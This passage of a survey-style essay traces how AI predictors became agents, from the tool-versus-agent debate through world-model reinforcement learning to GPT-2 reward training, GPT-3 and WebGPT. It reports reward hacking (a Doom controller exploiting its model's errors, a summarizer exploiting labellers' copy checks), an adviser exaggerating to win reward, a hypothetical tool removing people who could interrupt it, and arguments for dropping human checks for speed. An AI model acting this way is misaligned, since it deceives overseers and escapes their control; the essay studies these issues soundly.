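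Bostrom described a danger that could arise without human approval. A sufficiently capable tool might plan its own search for an answer, and the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt the search. He thought it might then be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which goals determined its behaviour. The writer Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in 2016 and later revised, also discusses this danger. Gwern had considered it mostly theoretical until OpenAI's language model GPT-3 proved good at imitating agents.

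### The human as bottleneck

Gwern's economic argument is that people slow agents down. It rests on Amdahl's law, which implies that if a human takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare an answer and a person takes one minute to check it. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 minutes instead of 10, and the person accounts for 92% of it. Removing the person would then make the process about 12 times faster, compared with about 1.1 times before the program sped up.

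Human involvement may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern reports that from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and players contributed mainly by preparing openings. People who rely on a system also lose practice at checking it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

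YouTube is a closer example of turning a predictor into an agent. It had recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, and then introduced a system trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The lead researcher said in 2019 that the new system was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The predictive model did not account for the later effects of its recommendations, while the new system could lead users towards unfamiliar videos.

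These examples favour the argument, because chess, trading and video recommendations all give quick and measurable results. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents elsewhere. People can also check answers in batches instead of one at a time. Reviewing a day's work in the evening causes little delay, but the system has already acted by then.

### Acting to predict better

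Gwern also argued that agents would be better than tools at prediction itself, because a system learns more if it can choose what to compute and which data to gather. Suppose engineers want to know the load at which a type of metal bar breaks, between 0 and 1,000 kg. If they test new bars at random loads, they need about 2,000 tests to find it to within about 1 kg. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, they need 10, because halving 1,000 ten times gives just under 1. In general, the number of random tests grows in proportion to the precision required, while the number of chosen tests grows only with its logarithm. Computer scientists call choosing data in this way *active learning*.

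The essay describes similar choices at every level of machine learning. An attention mechanism focuses a network's computation on the most relevant parts of its input, and other methods let the network run longer on hard problems. During training, a program can choose which examples to use, how fast to learn or even how to design the network. It can also run experiments outside the computer. A predictor trained only on games between good Go players may respond badly to a foolish strategy, because good players never tried it. An agent that explores will have encountered such strategies and learned to counter them.

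AlphaGo, one of the essay's examples, only partly supports this. Its value network was trained on games from self-play, but its search worked better with the original network that predicted human moves than with the copy improved by reinforcement learning.

The argument also uses a very broad idea of action. An attention mechanism selects what to process, but it is still part of a predictor, since ordinary training on prediction errors can produce it and its choices need not affect anything outside the calculation. Active learning is closer to agency because it selects actions for their expected results, although its goal may be only to estimate accurately when a bar breaks. Karnofsky's tool could also suggest the next test and leave a human to run it. The delay would hardly matter for ten tests but might for millions, so the intelligence argument depends largely on the economic one.

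### Do agents include tools?

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so every tool is also a possible agent. If T is the set of tools, A is the larger set of agents and V(x) is how well system x performs, then

max{x in A} V(x) ≥ max{x in T} V(x),

because adding options can't lower a maximum. This is correct, but it concerns the best system that could exist. Training may not find that system, and Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

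Suppose a tool refers every case to a human, which is worth 5 per case. An agent can either refer a case or act by itself. Acting is worth 8 in 95% of cases and −100 in the other 5%, the dangerous ones. An ideal agent would recognise the dangerous cases and refer only those, averaging 7.85. But an agent that practises on 20 cases has a 36% chance of meeting no dangerous ones. It might then learn always to act, which is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6 on average, less than the tool's 5.

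The proof also compares agents and tools only by V. An agent with access to a bank account costs more to insure and protect from hackers than a tool without one, even if it never spends anything. If V leaves out these costs, the agent with the highest V may not be the best one to own. Since the maximum V can be the same for both, the proof also gives no reason to expect a large gap.

Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is purely a tool. Google probably runs constant experiments to increase its use, and drivers who follow its directions generate new data as they move. The software and the company together might therefore form what Gwern calls a "secret agent" that pursues user traffic and advertising revenue. Kenton and colleagues' definition similarly counts a policy and the process that trains it as one agent.

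### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone would need a single general agent. Developers make AI systems to provide services, such as translation. As they automate their own research, they can develop new services faster. Drexler called the eventual result *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of systems that together could do almost any task. Bostrom had argued in 2014 that nobody could write separate software for every job in a modern economy, partly because the jobs would change before the software was finished. Drexler's answer is that AI services can also develop new services.

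Drexler's proposal allowed for agents and RL. A delivery drone that plans its own route is an agent, but its task ends when the parcel arrives. Drexler argued that RL could train systems for limited tasks like this one, and that a collection of such systems need not behave like one agent with a single goal. A translation system could also know a great deal about the world without having any purpose beyond translation.

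He also argued that people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in every step, so their slowness need not be a bottleneck. He saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. For example, a retailer might let software set thousands of prices a day but would gain almost nothing by saving an afternoon on its yearly decision about where to open shops.

Drexler distinguished advisers that aim for good results from advisers that predict the results of each option. An adviser rewarded whenever a traveller arrives on time might exaggerate the train's delays to get the traveller onto a plane. One that only has to estimate the chance of arriving on time for each option gains nothing by exaggerating. He warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages people find appealing.

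Drexler makes a good case that broad ability doesn't require a unified agent, but it is harder to show that people won't build one anyway. Someone could use a version of Tallinn's master program to connect a planning service to services that write messages, spend money and run code. Drexler lists the creation of dangerous agents among the risks of his model, and calls for more research on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

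### The expectations as forecasts

Except for Tallinn's, these expectations came without dates or probabilities. In June 2011 he summarised Karnofsky as at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be a tool like Google Maps, that it would have no harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn himself gave this combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the discussion obsolete before AGI arrived, or that he and Tallinn were both thinking about the subject wrongly.

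Karnofsky also doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, because that approach seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world. The table restates the main expectations so that they can be checked against later events.

| Author | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | General AI will be a tool by default, and developers will let it act only when they are very confident that this is safe. | Developers widely release agents while reporting serious failures that they can't prevent. |
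| Karnofsky, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Trial and error will not produce general AI. | RL contributes much of the ability of the most general systems. |
| Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | A short program will be enough to turn a capable predictor into an agent, and competition will reduce the time spent waiting for humans. | Wrapping a capable predictor takes years of research, or competing developers keep human approval for every step. |
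| Yudkowsky | A capable adviser will be almost as hard to make safe as a capable agent. | Advisers become reliable and understandable without most of the work that agents need. |
| Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents* | Capable tools asked for the best plan will often propose that they be allowed to act. | Such proposals stay rare even when they would be the cheapest option. |
| Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* | Users will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools. | Tools keep most of a competitive market in which equally good agents are available. |
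| Gwern, in the same essay | The best predictors will choose their own data and computation. | Systems trained passively on fixed data remain the best predictors. |
| Drexler | Broad ability will come from many limited services, and organisations will keep strategic decisions in human hands. | A unified agent does valuable work that collections of services can't, or organisations gain a large advantage by giving AI control of strategy. |

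## Agents that plan or practise inside learned models, 2015 to 2023

Karnofsky doubted trial and error because it seemed to need a perfect simulation of the real world. AlphaGo had a perfect simulation of Go because its programmers wrote in the rules. Nobody can write down the rules of most real tasks, so researchers trained neural networks to learn them from video. The networks predicted what a screen or camera would show after each action, and an agent could then plan or practise inside the predictions. Going from predictor to agent took five months for a robot that pushed objects, but nearly four years for Atari games.

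### Predicted Atari games

In July 2015, Oh, Guo and colleagues trained networks to predict the next frame of an Atari game from the recent frames and the player's action (*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*). For each game, they recorded about 500,000 frames of play by DQN, a program that had learned Atari games from the screen and the score. To look further ahead, a network took its own predictions as input. In some games, the predicted frames stayed realistic for 100 steps (about seven seconds of play) or more.

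The team also tested whether the predictions helped an agent. DQN normally explores by making random moves, but they had it choose the move whose predicted frame least resembled the frames it had just seen. In Freeway, where the player has to reach the top lane of a road, random exploration took 460,000 steps to earn its first reward, and the new method took 86. In Q\*bert, DQN's average score rose from 3,876 to 8,238. So the predictor was already part of an agent in the paper that introduced it. But DQN still learned from the real game. It couldn't have learned inside the predictor, which generated frames but no rewards, and Oh and colleagues left that step to future work.

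An agent that learned inside a predictor and could compete with ordinary ones arrived in March 2019, when Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, presented SimPLe. It works in a loop:

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps.
2. A video predictor trains on the recordings and learns to predict rewards as well as frames.
3. The policy practises inside the predictor, using ordinary RL.
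4. The improved policy goes back to the real game and collects new recordings.

After 15 rounds, the agent had played the real game for a little under two hours. It had taken 15.2 million steps in the predicted game, about 150 for each step in the real one.

With this little real experience, SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow, a successor to DQN, on almost all of 26 games. On Freeway, Rainbow needed more than ten times as much play to reach the same score. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow to learn from little data, after which each method scored higher on 13 games. SimPLe's advantage also disappeared with more experience. It used an RL method called PPO for its practice, and at 500,000 steps it only matched PPO trained directly on the real game. The lag from July 2015 to March 2019 is 44 months, and even then the agent was competitive only when real experience was scarce.

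Some of the changes in between were simple. Oh and colleagues' networks often left the bullets out of Space Invaders, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect the average error of a frame. A policy that practised in such a game would never learn to dodge bullets. Kaiser and colleagues made their training ignore any pixel that the network already predicted with more than 97% confidence. They think this shifted the training towards small but important things, such as the ball in Pong. They also gave the network random inputs, so that it could predict one of several possible futures. In Kung Fu Master, the next group of opponents varies, and a predictor without randomness tends to draw a blur of all the possibilities.

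### Robots that plan with video

*Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (Finn, Goodfellow and Levine, May 2016) trained a network to predict video of real robots. Ten robot arms pushed hundreds of objects around in bins, producing 1.5 million frames of video. The network learned to predict how the pixels of the last frame would move after each command to the arm. Because it moved existing pixels instead of generating the objects' appearance, it also worked on objects that weren't in its training data.

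*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, October 2016) used almost the same network to control a robot. A user marks a pixel on an object and the place where it should go. The predictor gives the probability that a sequence of arm movements will bring the pixel there. For example, if each of three pushes has a 90% chance of moving the pixel one square to the right, the chance that it ends up three squares to the right is 0.9³, or 73%.

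The planner tries 40 random sequences of movements, keeps the 10 most likely to succeed, and samples new ones that resemble them. After four rounds, the robot makes the first movement of the best sequence, takes another picture and plans again. It replans about every 200 milliseconds, using a single round of 20 sequences once it is moving.

On ten pushing tasks, the marked pixel started an average of 5.1 pixels from its target and finished 2.5 away, in an image 64 pixels wide. Finn and Levine also tried several simple rules for comparison. The best of these, which moved the arm toward the target and kept correcting, left the pixel an average of 3.2 away. The robot sometimes failed because its arm hid the object and the program tracked the arm instead. It also misjudged the weight of an empty bottle and pushed it sideways instead of rotating it.

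The robot took five months and the Atari agent took 44 months, partly because the robot's task was much easier for a predictor. The planner looked only three steps ahead, about 0.8 seconds, and was repeatedly corrected using new pictures. The user also supplied the goal directly, so the network didn't have to learn to predict rewards. An Atari policy has to learn from rewards that may come hundreds of steps after the actions that earned them.

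The two agents also had to meet very different standards. Finn and Levine compared theirs with simple rules and did not aim for the best possible pushing, whereas Kaiser and colleagues had to match programs that many researchers had spent years improving. The Atari lag would be zero if it ended when an agent first used the predictor to choose actions, because Oh and colleagues' exploration method already did that. As with AlphaGo, the people who built the robot predictor had meant to use it to choose actions. Their May paper named robot control as a key application, and two of its three authors wrote the October paper.

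### World Models and an agent that exploited its simulator

In March 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *World Models*, which shares its title with the 2026 survey. Their agent has three parts:

- **V**, for vision, is a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, z. It learns by trying to reconstruct the frame from the list. For a car-racing game, z has 32 numbers.
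- **M**, for memory, predicts the next z from the current z, the action and h, a running summary of what has happened so far. It gives a probability distribution instead of a single guess.
- **C**, the controller, picks the action. It is a single formula, a = W[z h] + b, where W and b are weights that it has to learn.

In the racing game, V has 4.3 million adjustable weights, M has 420,000 and C has 867. V and M learned from 10,000 recordings of random driving without any reward signal, so M is strictly a predictor. C learned by an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly different sets of weights and moves towards those that score best.

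For racing, the controller (C) practised in the real game and used the predictive model (M) only as a source of information. When C received only z, the compressed current frame, it averaged 632 points, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. When C also received h, M's hidden state, it averaged 906. The game counts as solved at an average of 900, and Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier program that had reached that score.

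The second experiment used a scene from the shooting game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs from monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and 750 counts as solving it. This time M also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame, and C practised entirely inside M. When Ha and Schmidhuber put the finished controller into the real game, it survived for about 1,100 steps on average.

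In their first attempts, the controller, C, had found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, or that made a fireball vanish as it started to form. These tricks worked only because of errors in M. They were easy to find because C received h, M's internal summary, and so could learn which movements pushed M into a harmless state. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

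Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls how far M strays from its most likely prediction. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score inside M | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
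| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it got a nearly perfect score in practice but did worse in the real game than a player moving at random, who survives for 210 steps. More randomness made the tricks unreliable, and also made practice harder than the real game. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller's average score in the real game fell again, although its results varied much less from run to run. The two controllers with the highest scores inside M had the lowest real ones, so Ha and Schmidhuber could find the right temperature only by trying the controllers in the real game.

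M and its agent appeared in the same paper, so there is no lag between them. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to work by Schmidhuber in 1990 and concludes that only the tools were new.

### PlaNet

In November 2018, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, presented PlaNet, which plans with its world model instead of practising in it. Like M, the model works on a compressed *latent state* instead of on images. It has two parts, which at each step follow

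hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) and sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ).

Here a is the action. The model computes the first part, h, from the past without randomness, which helps it retain information about things such as a cart that has rolled out of the camera's view. It draws the second part, s, at random from a distribution that depends on h, so it can represent several possible futures. The agent didn't learn at all without the random part. Hafner and colleagues point out that a planner can easily exploit the errors of a model that allows only one future.

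At each step, PlaNet samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and adds up the rewards that its model predicts for each. It keeps the best 100 and samples new sequences similar to them, for ten rounds in total. It then carries out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again. Evaluating 10,000 sequences per decision is feasible because the model predicts rewards directly from the latent state, without generating images.

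PlaNet collects its own data. It starts with five episodes of random movement, then adds new ones by planning with the model it has learned so far. It needed these added episodes to succeed on three of six tasks.

The tasks involved simulated bodies seen through a camera, such as a walking robot and a cup that has to catch a ball. PlaNet averaged 816 points after 1,000 episodes. D4PG, a strong agent that learned directly from reward without a world model, averaged 881 after 100,000 episodes. PlaNet's planner averaged 880 when it used the true simulator instead of the learned model. The learned model's errors therefore lowered the score by only about 7%, at least when planning 12 decisions ahead.

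### MuZero

All these models learned partly by trying to reproduce images. MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, never predicts what it will see. It is a descendant of AlphaGo by way of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero's search used the rules of each game to work out the position after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with three learned functions:

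- The *representation function*, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into an internal state. (This h has nothing to do with the h in PlaNet.)
- The *dynamics function*, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes an internal state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state.
- The *prediction function*, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), takes an internal state and returns a probability for each possible next action and a *value*, the total reward to expect from there on.

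The superscript k counts imagined steps. Training does not require the internal state to look like a board or a screen, or to contain enough information to redraw one. If clouds drift across the background of a video game without affecting the score, a video predictor has to learn how they move, but MuZero can ignore them.

#### The search

MuZero chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation starts at the present internal state, s⁰, and at each step follows the action with the highest

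Q + c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N).

This is AlphaGo's rule, with P now coming from the prediction function and with one factor that the simplified formula for AlphaGo left out. ΣN is the total number of tries for all actions at that point. As it rises, the second term grows for neglected actions, so the search eventually returns to them. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero first rescales the average results, Q, to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the search.

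When a simulation reaches an action the search hasn't tried, MuZero applies g once to get the predicted reward and new state, and f once to get the probabilities and value. It then updates Q, the average result, for each action along the path. Suppose the path has two steps with predicted rewards of 1 and 0, the value at the end is 10, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The result for the first action is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, which MuZero includes in that action's Q.

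The search gets a list of legal moves only for the real position. It could try illegal moves in imagined positions, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games.

#### The training

All three functions train together on recordings of MuZero's own play. The program takes a moment t from a recording, computes the internal state, and feeds the next five actions actually taken through g one after another. It then compares the predictions at each step with what really happened. The quantity it tries to make small is

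loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to 5 and each ℓ measures the difference between a target and a prediction:

- u is the reward that the game actually gave.
- z is the target for the value. In board games, it is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows, with later rewards counting for slightly less.
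- π is the share of simulations in which the search tried each action.
- The last term discourages large network weights θ. This c is a small constant, unrelated to the one in the search.

MuZero improves because of the third comparison. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 40%, but the search looks ahead and tries that move in 70% of its simulations. Training pushes the network's probability towards 70%. The next search then starts from better probabilities and can improve on them again.

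#### The results

MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go, although its network did less computation per position, and matched it in chess and shogi. Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 307, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, or 3,659% on this scale. The table compares MuZero over 57 games with the best earlier agents, none of which used a world model. The bottom two rows show agents with much less experience.

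| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Frames of experience per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |
| LASER | 431% | not reported | 200 million |

MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, gets more out of old recordings by repeating the search on them with its latest network. MuZero beat SimPLe on every game that both had played, but the comparison means little because SimPLe had seen only about 400,000 frames. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 points. Rewards are so rare in that game that a model trained only on rewards and values has very little to learn from.

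Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how far the search could rely on the learned model. They trained MuZero to play Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move. When they then allowed up to 10 seconds, it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, which used the true rules. In Atari games, the gains from longer searches stopped at around 100 simulations, probably because the model was less accurate there.

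No separate predictor came before MuZero, so there is no lag between predictor and agent to measure. Its model is also unusually hard to separate from its goal. A planner can use Finn and colleagues' video predictor to push different objects to different places by changing only the target. MuZero's internal state needs to keep only what matters for the score of one game, so giving it a different goal would probably mean retraining it.

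### Dreamer

PlaNet planned only 12 decisions ahead and had to start its planning again for each decision. A month after MuZero, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, kept PlaNet's world model but replaced the planner with a policy that learns by practising in it. Their agent, Dreamer, alternates between training the model on all its past experience, training the policy inside the model, and acting in the real environment to collect more experience.

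The model has three main parts. The first infers the current latent state from the previous state, the last action and the new image. The second predicts the next state from the current state and action, without an image. The third predicts the reward from the state. Imagined practice starts from a state the agent has visited and uses only the last two parts. This takes so little memory that thousands of imagined sequences can run at once.

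Each imagined sequence stops after a fixed number of steps, so the policy could become short-sighted. To prevent this, Dreamer trains a value network to estimate the rewards still to come. If we use k steps of predicted rewards and leave the rest to the value network, the estimate for a state is

Vₖ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × v(sₖ),

where γ makes later rewards count for less. A small k relies heavily on the value network and a large k relies heavily on the world model, so Dreamer takes a weighted average over different k. Suppose γ is 0.9, each step earns a reward of 1, and the value network gives 10 after one step and 8 after two. Then V₁ = 1 + 9 = 10 and V₂ = 1 + 0.9 + 6.48 = 8.38. With equal weights, the estimate is 9.19.

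Dreamer also learns from more detailed feedback than the controller in *World Models*, which received only a total score for each run. Because Dreamer's policy, world model and value network are all neural networks, it can calculate how a small change in each action would change the estimated value, and adjust the policy accordingly.

Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer, an agent that practised in its own predictions, averaged 823 points after 5 million steps on 20 control tasks with camera images, compared with 332 for PlaNet. Dreamer also beat D4PG, a strong conventional agent that averaged 786 after 100 million steps, 20 times as many.

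Ten months later, in October 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presented DreamerV2, whose latent state uses discrete values. It was the first agent to reach human-level performance on a standard set of 55 Atari games by learning inside a separately trained world model. After 200 million frames, and with the same computing budget, it outperformed Rainbow and IQN, the best agents that ran on a single graphics processor. This result is much stronger than SimPLe's. If we take it as the end point for Oh and colleagues' predictor, the lag is 63 months instead of 44.

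#### Diamonds in Minecraft

The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in January 2023. RL systems often need careful adjustment for each new kind of task, but *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The best known of these tasks is finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game about digging and building in a world of blocks.

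A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, they have to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron for a third, and then dig out a diamond deep underground. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the paper on Dreamer 4, this takes experienced human players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent that acts at random will practically never complete these steps in the right order.

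DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without learning from human players. It learned a world model from its own attempts and practised inside that model. But it was far from reliable: *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 succeeded only occasionally, and suggests that its model may forget too much over such a long task.

These results are evidence against Karnofsky's assumption that trial and error needs a perfect simulation, since Dreamer learned from imperfect ones. But the results came from games and simulated bodies, where the agent could fail thousands of times without consequence while its model improved.

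### Compounding error

When a predictor runs on its own output, small mistakes grow into large ones. Oh and colleagues give an example from a game with corridors, in which their network placed the player's character one or two pixels short of a junction. The real character turned upward into the side passage, but the predicted one hadn't reached the junction, so it couldn't turn and kept going right. After a few more frames, the predicted game bore little resemblance to the real one.

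If a predictor has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins everything after it, the chance that a whole sequence is right falls like this:

| Number of steps | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 3 (Finn and Levine's robot) | 97% |
| 12 (PlaNet) | 89% |
| 50 (SimPLe) | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real errors are rarely this clear-cut, since many do no harm and some cancel out. But an agent that searches for the plan its model rates highest tends to find the harmful ones. Suppose a model badly overrates one plan in every 1,000. Ten random plans have about a 1% chance of including one of these. A planner that compares 10,000, as PlaNet does, will almost certainly find one and choose it over all the sound plans. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still mislead any agent that optimises against it, as happened in Doom.

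The successful systems dealt with this mainly by using the model only for short stretches. Finn and Levine's robot and PlaNet replanned after every action. SimPLe restarted its practice from a real recorded frame every 50 steps. Runs of 100 steps worked slightly worse, and in the game Seaquest, runs of 1,000 steps without these restarts worked much worse. Fresh data also helped, because a policy's trick that works only in the model will fail in the real game, and the next round of training can then correct the model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M only once, on random play, so they had to rely on randomness instead.

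Compounding error is probably the main reason it took so long to train a competitive Atari agent inside a predictor. Kaiser and colleagues call it the fundamental difficulty, and their Seaquest test suggests that a straightforward attempt in 2015 would have failed. But it can't explain all 44 months. Sutton had already used short practice runs from remembered situations in Dyna in 1990, and Oh and colleagues' predictor stayed realistic for more than 50 steps in some games. That predictor didn't predict rewards and it lost small objects, but neither problem is related to compounding. By 2016 another group had added rewards to a predictor of this kind, but didn't use it to train a policy.

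Few people seem to have tried using a world model to learn to play video games from images, and Kaiser and colleagues were surprised to find "virtually no work" on it. The most successful agents learned directly from the score, and each improvement in them raised the standard for world models. Simulated practice also took a lot of computation, since SimPLe had to generate about 15 million frames for each game. A well-funded team that set out in 2015 to build a game-playing agent with a world model might have finished well before 2019.

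## Text and sequence predictors are first made to act, 2017 to 2022

The world models in the previous section took actions as input because their builders wanted to use them for control. Language models began with only text that people had written for other purposes, and had no actions, rewards or environment, so they are a better test of how easily a pure predictor becomes an agent. OpenAI trained GPT-2 using rewards seven months after announcing it, and GPT-3 was translating English into computer commands within about a week of its commercial launch.

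### From the transformer to GPT-3

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

If "kettle" has a 2% chance of following "the", and "boiled" has a 10% chance of following "the kettle", then "kettle boiled" has a 0.2% chance of following "the". Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probabilities to real text. To generate new text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

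In June 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all later language models. For each token, a transformer calculates how relevant the other tokens are and combines information from them, weighted by relevance. To predict the next word after "Maria had left her keys in the car, so she walked back to the", it can give most of the weight to "keys" and "car", however far back they are.

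OpenAI's GPT models are transformers that predict each token from only the earlier ones. Marginal Revolution's *gpt 3 etc* (2020) dates the first to June 2018, GPT-2 to February 2019 and GPT-3 to May 2020. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights in February 2019 and the full version, with 1.5 billion, that November. GPT-3 was 116 times larger than the full GPT-2. According to the essay *GPT 3*, the practical difference was that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt. Anyone who wanted to build an agent around it could therefore do so without training it first.

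### Training GPT-2 on reward

In September 2019, a team at OpenAI used RL to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), starts from the observation that a language model is already a policy. Given an article x, the model assigns a probability ρ(y | x) to every possible summary y, and RL can shift those probabilities.

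The reward came from human judgements. Labellers saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give each continuation a score r, such that the chance of a labeller picking it is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. For example, a continuation that scores 1 against three that score 0 has a 48% chance. The team then trained the language model, now written π, to maximise

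r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original predictor. Without it, the policy would produce text that scores well but makes no sense. For a given r, the ideal policy gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) × e^(r/β), so the finished agent is the original predictor with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose GPT-2 gives a dull continuation a probability of 0.8 and a cheerful one 0.2, the dull one scores 0 and the cheerful one 1, and β is 0.5. The dull continuation then has a weight of 0.8 and the cheerful one a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, so the ideal policy writes the cheerful one about 65% of the time.

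With 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's "positive and happy" continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarization went less well, as the model had mostly learned to copy after 60,000 labels. In its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 98% of the sentences came straight from the article. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, though copying the article's first three sentences did better still. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy, and that the model exploited this.

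Researchers had been applying RL to text since at least 2015, for instance to raise the scores of translation systems. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a large general-purpose predictor. The resulting model was an agent only in a limited sense, since each episode ended after it wrote one piece of text. But it was no longer purely a predictor, because it was trained with a reward that depended on readers' reactions.

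In 2021, Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret trained GPT-2 further on 3,553 examples from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The resulting agent did much better than the game's standard one.

### GPT-3 at the command line

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened GPT-3 to outside developers through an API, which let their programs send the model text and receive a continuation. Gwern later recalled that within a few weeks someone had connected GPT-3 to a command line, where typed commands control a computer, and tried to make it autonomous.

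On 18 June 2020, Towards Data Science's *The Way you Write Code Is About to Change* introduced OpenAI's API to programmers with English requests and the matching commands. *OpenAI natural language shell example*, posted by the GitHub user RA80533, contains a prompt that lists six such pairs, such as "List files" with `ls -l`. It then adds the user's own request in the same format, so that the most likely continuation is a suitable command. The example command for counting files also counts a heading line, so its answer is one too high.

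The evidence for the attempt at autonomy is Gwern's memory, but the attempt would have taken very little work. A program that displays the command is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Adding a line of code that runs the command and a loop that feeds back the result turns it into Tallinn's master program. Nobody seems to have measured in 2020 whether GPT-3 could do anything useful in such a loop. If Gwern is right, the first demonstration came about a month after GPT-3's publication.

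### WebGPT

OpenAI itself built the first well-measured agent based on GPT-3. In December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3's publication, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave the model a web browser (*WebGPT*, 2021).

The browser was text-only. At each step, the model received a summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page, and had to reply with a command. It could search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, or quote a passage to use as a reference. Any other text counted as a wasted move. The summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model ended the browsing or ran out of moves (100 in the tests), it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

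GPT-3 didn't know the format of these commands, so the team trained it in stages:

1. People answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, and the model learned to predict their commands.
2. Labellers compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. The team improved the browsing model against the reward model, either with RL or by producing up to 64 answers and keeping the one that scored highest.

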